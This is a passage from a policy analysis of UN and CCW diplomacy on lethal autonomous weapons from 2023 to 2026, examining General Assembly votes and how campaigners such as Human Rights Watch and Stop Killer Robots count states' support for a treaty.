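The General Assembly route made more progress. In October 2022, a few weeks before *An Agenda for Action* appeared, 70 states issued a joint statement in the First Committee supporting internationally agreed rules and limits. A year later the committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), while China and Israel were among the abstainers.

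The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect the views of governments and others. António Guterres published the results on 6 August 2024, based on 58 submissions representing more than 73 countries and another 33 from the Red Cross and civil society groups. Stop Killer Robots' researchers found that 47 of the 58 government submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Guterres repeated his call for states to conclude a treaty by 2026. He wrote that it should ban weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. He also described the General Assembly as "a venue for inclusive discussions" but did not ask states to negotiate there. Human Rights Watch went further and told governments that they needed a new forum to meet the deadline.

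The Assembly took a smaller step in its 2024 resolution, which provided for talks in New York open to all UN members. The resolution also urged the CCW's parties to finish the GGE's work, preferably by the end of 2025. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the resolution in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

Officials from 96 countries, at least two dozen of which had not joined the CCW, attended the New York consultations in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) explained that the agenda was meant to give more time to subjects the Geneva talks had neglected, such as human rights, ethics and security. Algeria said that the weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life", and El Salvador and Ireland raised similar concerns. Austria, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among the states worried about who would be held responsible for unlawful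 attacks. Human Rights Watch handed out *A Hazard to Human Rights* at the meeting. Afterwards, in Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025), Mary Wareham called on states to commit to opening treaty negotiations that year.

The First Committee's 2025 resolution, drafted by Austria and 30 co-sponsors, called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation". It encouraged "further exchanges" but did not provide for another meeting in New York. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to launch negotiations.

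The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152 in favour (December) | A report by the secretary-general on the views of states and others |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) | Open consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to negotiation |

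The Assembly total for 2023 comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and the one for 2025 from the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The committee and Assembly columns are not interchangeable. In 2024 the total rose by five between the two votes because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes in favour in the Assembly. Comparing the committee's 164 votes in 2023 with the Assembly's 166 in 2024 would show a rise of two, but the Assembly total rose from 152 to 166.

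In 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This is probably the First Committee vote, since the campaign used committee totals in its headlines in the three previous years.

These votes complicate the argument of *An Agenda for Action*. Russia cannot veto anything in the General Assembly, so the majority could have opened negotiations there from 2023 to 2025. Each time it asked for something less, so the need for consensus was evidently not the only obstacle. Stop Killer Robots described the 2025 text as an attempt to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome, which suggests that many governments in favour of a treaty still preferred to get it in Geneva, or at least did not want to be blamed for abandoning the talks there. Some may also have voted for the resolutions because they required so little.

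### Back to Geneva in 2026

In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked the CCW's parties to adopt a mandate at their November conference to negotiate a binding instrument. In 2022 it had called this forum incapable of a credible outcome.

Human Rights Watch turned back to Geneva because circumstances had changed. The GGE now had a text, and by September a majority of the CCW's parties supported negotiations, which Human Rights Watch called "the strongest political momentum yet" for a treaty process there. The GGE's mandate was also about to end, so the parties had to decide what to do next. The General Assembly itself had sent the matter back to Geneva, so Human Rights Watch had little to gain by campaigning against the only forum where states were drafting. It had argued in 2022 that the goal mattered more than the forum, and on that view the return was a change of tactics.

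In August, the wider campaign, Stop Killer Robots, advised states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the choice of forum was "less important than starting the process itself", and that those willing to negotiate should go ahead even if others refused. The paper also described how states could avoid the consensus rule while staying within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the secretary-general then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 of the 128, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state.

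Seventy parties had said that they supported negotiations, enough on paper to call a conference. But a government that supports negotiations among all parties may still be unwilling to call a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States. Article 8 also provides that such a conference would adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which opponents could read as requiring consensus again.

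Human Rights Watch was disappointed with the November outcome, but it is unclear whether it will return to its 2022 advice. Rauf, the former atomic energy official, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them elsewhere if the CCW remains blocked. He expected their decision to depend on what the 2027 and 2028 talks produce and whether the majority has the political will to move. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until the end of 2028. In 2022, some of them told Human Rights Watch privately that they worried a rival process would look like bad faith, and that concern applies again while the experts are at work.

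## How are states' positions counted, and what do the counts show?

Much of Human Rights Watch's case for a treaty rests on how many governments agree with it. The counts have usually come from campaigners, including Human Rights Watch and its partners, which since 2013 have published totals of states that want a ban, a treaty or the start of negotiations.

### The 2020 survey

The most detailed of these counts is Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a 55-page survey by Mary Wareham, who was then also coordinating the campaign. She used public sources such as statements to UN bodies, and checked which countries had attended eight CCW meetings between 2014 and 2019. She found 97 countries that had explained their views in a multilateral forum since 2013, and wrote a short entry on each, citing its statements in footnotes.

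Of the 97, Human Rights Watch counted 85 as parties to the CCW, which then had 125. Another 20 parties had attended the talks without ever speaking, and 20 had not come at all, so the survey could not show what those 40 governments thought. (Two-thirds of the parties had therefore spoken, although the survey's summary mistakenly gives this as the share of the 97 that were parties.)

Wareham listed 30 countries that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. She described the others one by one rather than sorting them into fixed categories, often noting that a government "has not supported" a ban treaty or "has not commented" on one. Some countries outside the 30 also wanted new law. South Africa had asked since April 2018 for a binding instrument to regulate the weapons. Zambia had said that "a ban must be on the table" and later called for a treaty.

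Small differences could decide whether a state was on the list. According to its entry, Colombia called in April 2018 for a treaty to retain meaningful human control. That sounds much like South Africa's request, yet only Colombia was listed. Bolivia was listed based on a single comment in April 2015.

In the press release, Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote that most of the 97 countries wanted a new treaty. In the individual entries, however, only about 40 countries, fewer than half, had asked for binding rules or shown interest in them. Human Rights Watch presumably reached a majority by also counting joint statements, mainly those of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 125 mostly developing countries.

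China is the hardest state to classify. On 13 April 2018 it called for a ban, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) added it to the list the same day, with an asterisk because China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. Two years later, Human Rights Watch included China among the 30. It noted that the call did not cover development or production, which it found unsurprising given how advanced China was in pursuing the weapons, and that China had not explicitly repeated the call since. China therefore belongs in a count of states that wanted some new prohibition, but not in a count of those that wanted Human Rights Watch's treaty, which would also ban development and production.

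China also defined the weapons narrowly. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay, lists five features that China set out in 2018, including that nobody can stop the weapon after activation. A system with a working off switch would not qualify, so even a complete ban on use might not cover most real weapons. An analysis in Lawfare found "a degree of strategic ambiguity" in China's papers for the talks. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", so China could be counted as either a treaty supporter or undecided.

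### From a ban list to a treaty count

The 30 states in Wareham's survey match a list that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots updated regularly, whose first entry is Pakistan's call for a ban in May 2013. *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) listed 19 states, and *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019) listed 30. Wareham coordinated the campaign, so her survey adds detail but is not an independent check.

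The campaign also recorded when each country made its call. Eighteen of the 30 did so during four CCW meetings, in May 2014, April 2016, December 2016 and April 2018. Some of these governments had probably held the view for a while and were waiting for an occasion to state it, so the list grew partly because the meetings continued.

Human Rights Watch's later totals covered a broader group of states. In November 2022, after its own proposal had changed from a simple ban to prohibitions and regulations, Human Rights Watch (2022) counted more than 70 states that regarded a new treaty as necessary. Automated Decision Research, which Stop Killer Robots created in 2021 as its monitoring and research team, keeps a running total of states that support a legally binding instrument. *The Political Landscape*, an overview from April 2025, gives the team's figures as 129 in favour, 12 against and 54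 undecided. By September 2026 the number in favour was 130.

Some of the rise from 30 to 130 comes from a change in the test for counting states rather than from governments changing their minds. South Africa and Sri Lanka, for example, would already have counted in 2020 under the newer test.

News reports often treat support for a treaty as support for a ban. Fleck (2026), in *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that 127 countries "support the ban", although Automated Decision Research was counting support for a treaty, which might ban a few weapons and regulate the rest. After the November 2026 conference, The Brussels Times reported that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a "legally binding ban".

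### Who is ready to negotiate?

Campaigners have recently counted how many states would start negotiating from the rolling text that the GGE drafted. In September 2025, Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 countries, which called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* lists the 39 parties and three observers (Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand) that joined the statement. This count is the most reliable in the series because the governments themselves endorsed the same wording.

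Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains how the total grew from there. A November 2025 working paper had 44 sponsors, and 46 states had backed at least one of the two documents. In March 2026 another 26 states joined them through national or group statements, including one from the African Group. At the GGE's final session, 47 countries supported an updated joint statement. Four of them were new to the count, bringing the total to 76 states, including 70 CCW parties. In August Stop Killer Robots had counted over 70 states, including 66 parties, so the four new states appear to account for the whole increase.

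Seventy of the convention's 128 parties make up 55 per cent. That majority would matter under the convention's Article 8 procedure, but it cannot decide anything when decisions require consensus. In 2025 Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, welcomed the joint statement but described a veto by Russia, the United States or others as "bordering on likely".

The 76 states supported negotiating "an instrument", but Automated Decision Research pointed out that some had not yet explicitly supported a legal one. Human Rights Watch left out this qualification when it wrote that a record number of states supported "negotiations on legally binding rules".

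The 76 states also endorsed earlier versions of the text, dating from between May 2025 and 31 August 2026. Automated Decision Research published the total on 4 September, and that night the delegations removed several provisions. Some of the 76 may consider the weaker text a poorer basis for a treaty, or a few reluctant governments may now like it better.

The largest count came during the Review Conference, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 98 included states that were only open to a binding protocol, although the headline describes them all as supporters.

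### Why the figures do not form a trend

Each of these totals has a different condition for entry.

| States | Date | What put a state in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | August 2020 | Its own call for a ban, even one limited to use |
| More than 70 | November 2022 | The view that a new treaty is necessary |
| 42 | September 2025 | Joining a statement of readiness to negotiate from the GGE's text |
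| 130 | September 2026 | General support for a legally binding instrument |
| 76 | September 2026 | Support for negotiating from the GGE's text, alone or through a group |
| 98 | November 2026 | Support for a binding protocol, or openness to one |

The lists also contain different countries. Only 13 of the 42 states in the 2025 joint statement were among the 30 that had sought a ban in 2020. Algeria, Cuba and Egypt, all on the ban list since 2016 or earlier, did not join the statement. France did, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) had named it as an opponent of any treaty. The counts of 30, 42 and 76 therefore do not show the steady growth of one group.

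General Assembly votes are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, since the resolutions have called for much less than a treaty. When 166 countries voted for the 2024 resolution, Human Rights Watch (2024) quoted Wareham as seeing "strong appetite" for tackling the problem. But at least 37 of those countries were not among the 129 treaty supporters that Automated Decision Research listed the following April.

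The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), which does not belong to the campaign, found that states rarely voice the nuances of their positions, so the debate falsely looks like a yes-or-no choice on a treaty. Counts of treaty supporters probably strengthen that impression.

### How far to trust the counts

Group statements are the least reliable evidence of a state's position. In 2020 the campaign kept the statements of the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group separate from its list of 30, and encouraged the movement's members to confirm their support individually. Automated Decision Research now includes group statements in its count of states ready to negotiate. This adds states with small delegations that rarely make their own statements, but a government can let a group statement pass without agreeing with all of it. The Non-Aligned Movement has called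 for a binding instrument since 2018, yet Fleck lists three of its members, Belarus, India and North Korea, among the 12 opponents.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also overstated the movement's position. In its 2018 working paper, the movement asked for "prohibitions and regulations", but the campaign wrote that the movement's members "have continued to call for a ban".

Parts of the same government may disagree. In 2018 Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, urged other states to support a ban. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018), German officials then said that the government was not pursuing one for the time being and preferred a political declaration. In December 2019 Canada's prime minister told his foreign minister to work for a ban, although Canadian officials had not supported a treaty. Human Rights Watch made the cautious choice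 to leave both countries off its list.

The counts can also include positions stated by former governments. Bolivia was still on the ban list in 2020, five years after its only comment and after a change of government. Automated Decision Research seems to revise its classifications, because its total of treaty supporters fell from 129 in April 2025 to 127 in January 2026 before rising again. The totals alone do not show which countries' classifications changed, or why.

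Human Rights Watch and its partners decide which statements qualify, and as advocates they have an interest in a high number. But they also publish much of the evidence that a sceptic would need. The 2020 entries include details that weaken the headline figure, such as the limits of China's call, and Automated Decision Research keeps a page on each state. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report* (2024) warns that its short summaries lose nuance and directs readers to those pages.

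Researchers at Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict used both the Human Rights Watch survey and the campaign's list to find material for *A compilation of materials apparently reflective of states' views*. They evidently found both useful as guides to the sources, but this does not confirm that the totals are correct.

Even an accurate total gives every state the same weight, though some take a much larger part in the talks than others. Automated Decision Research found that 26 countries spoke five times or more at the GGE's March 2026 session, with Russia speaking most often. Thirteen of the 26 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. Support was 50 per cent among these most active delegations, compared with about two-thirds of all states.

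### Did Human Rights Watch change anyone's position?

The totals record what governments said but not what persuaded them. Direct evidence of Human Rights Watch's influence is scarce and comes mostly from campaigners. Stop Killer Robots' *New Human Rights Watch Report* says the 2020 survey "spurred parliamentary questions" and media scrutiny, but the campaign was assessing a report by its own coordinator.

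New Zealand is a more concrete example. Its disarmament minister said in 2019 that international law already set limits on autonomous weapons. In August 2020 local campaigners cited the new survey in a statement on the news site Scoop that pressed the government to support treaty negotiations. By September 2025 New Zealand had joined the joint statement, and in November 2026 it was among the countries that proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. The campaigners may have influenced this change, but New Zealand had also heard the case for a treaty from other governments, the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general. To separate these causes, a researcher would need officials' accounts of why the policy changed, or a comparison with similar governments that campaigners had not lobbied.

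The counts show more clearly where persuasion has failed. In March 2020 the campaign named eight firm opponents of a treaty: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them were still among the 12 opponents that Fleck listed in January 2026. Turkey was not on that list, but it still opposed a treaty in September. Only France had clearly changed its position, and its support for negotiations did not commit it to a binding result.
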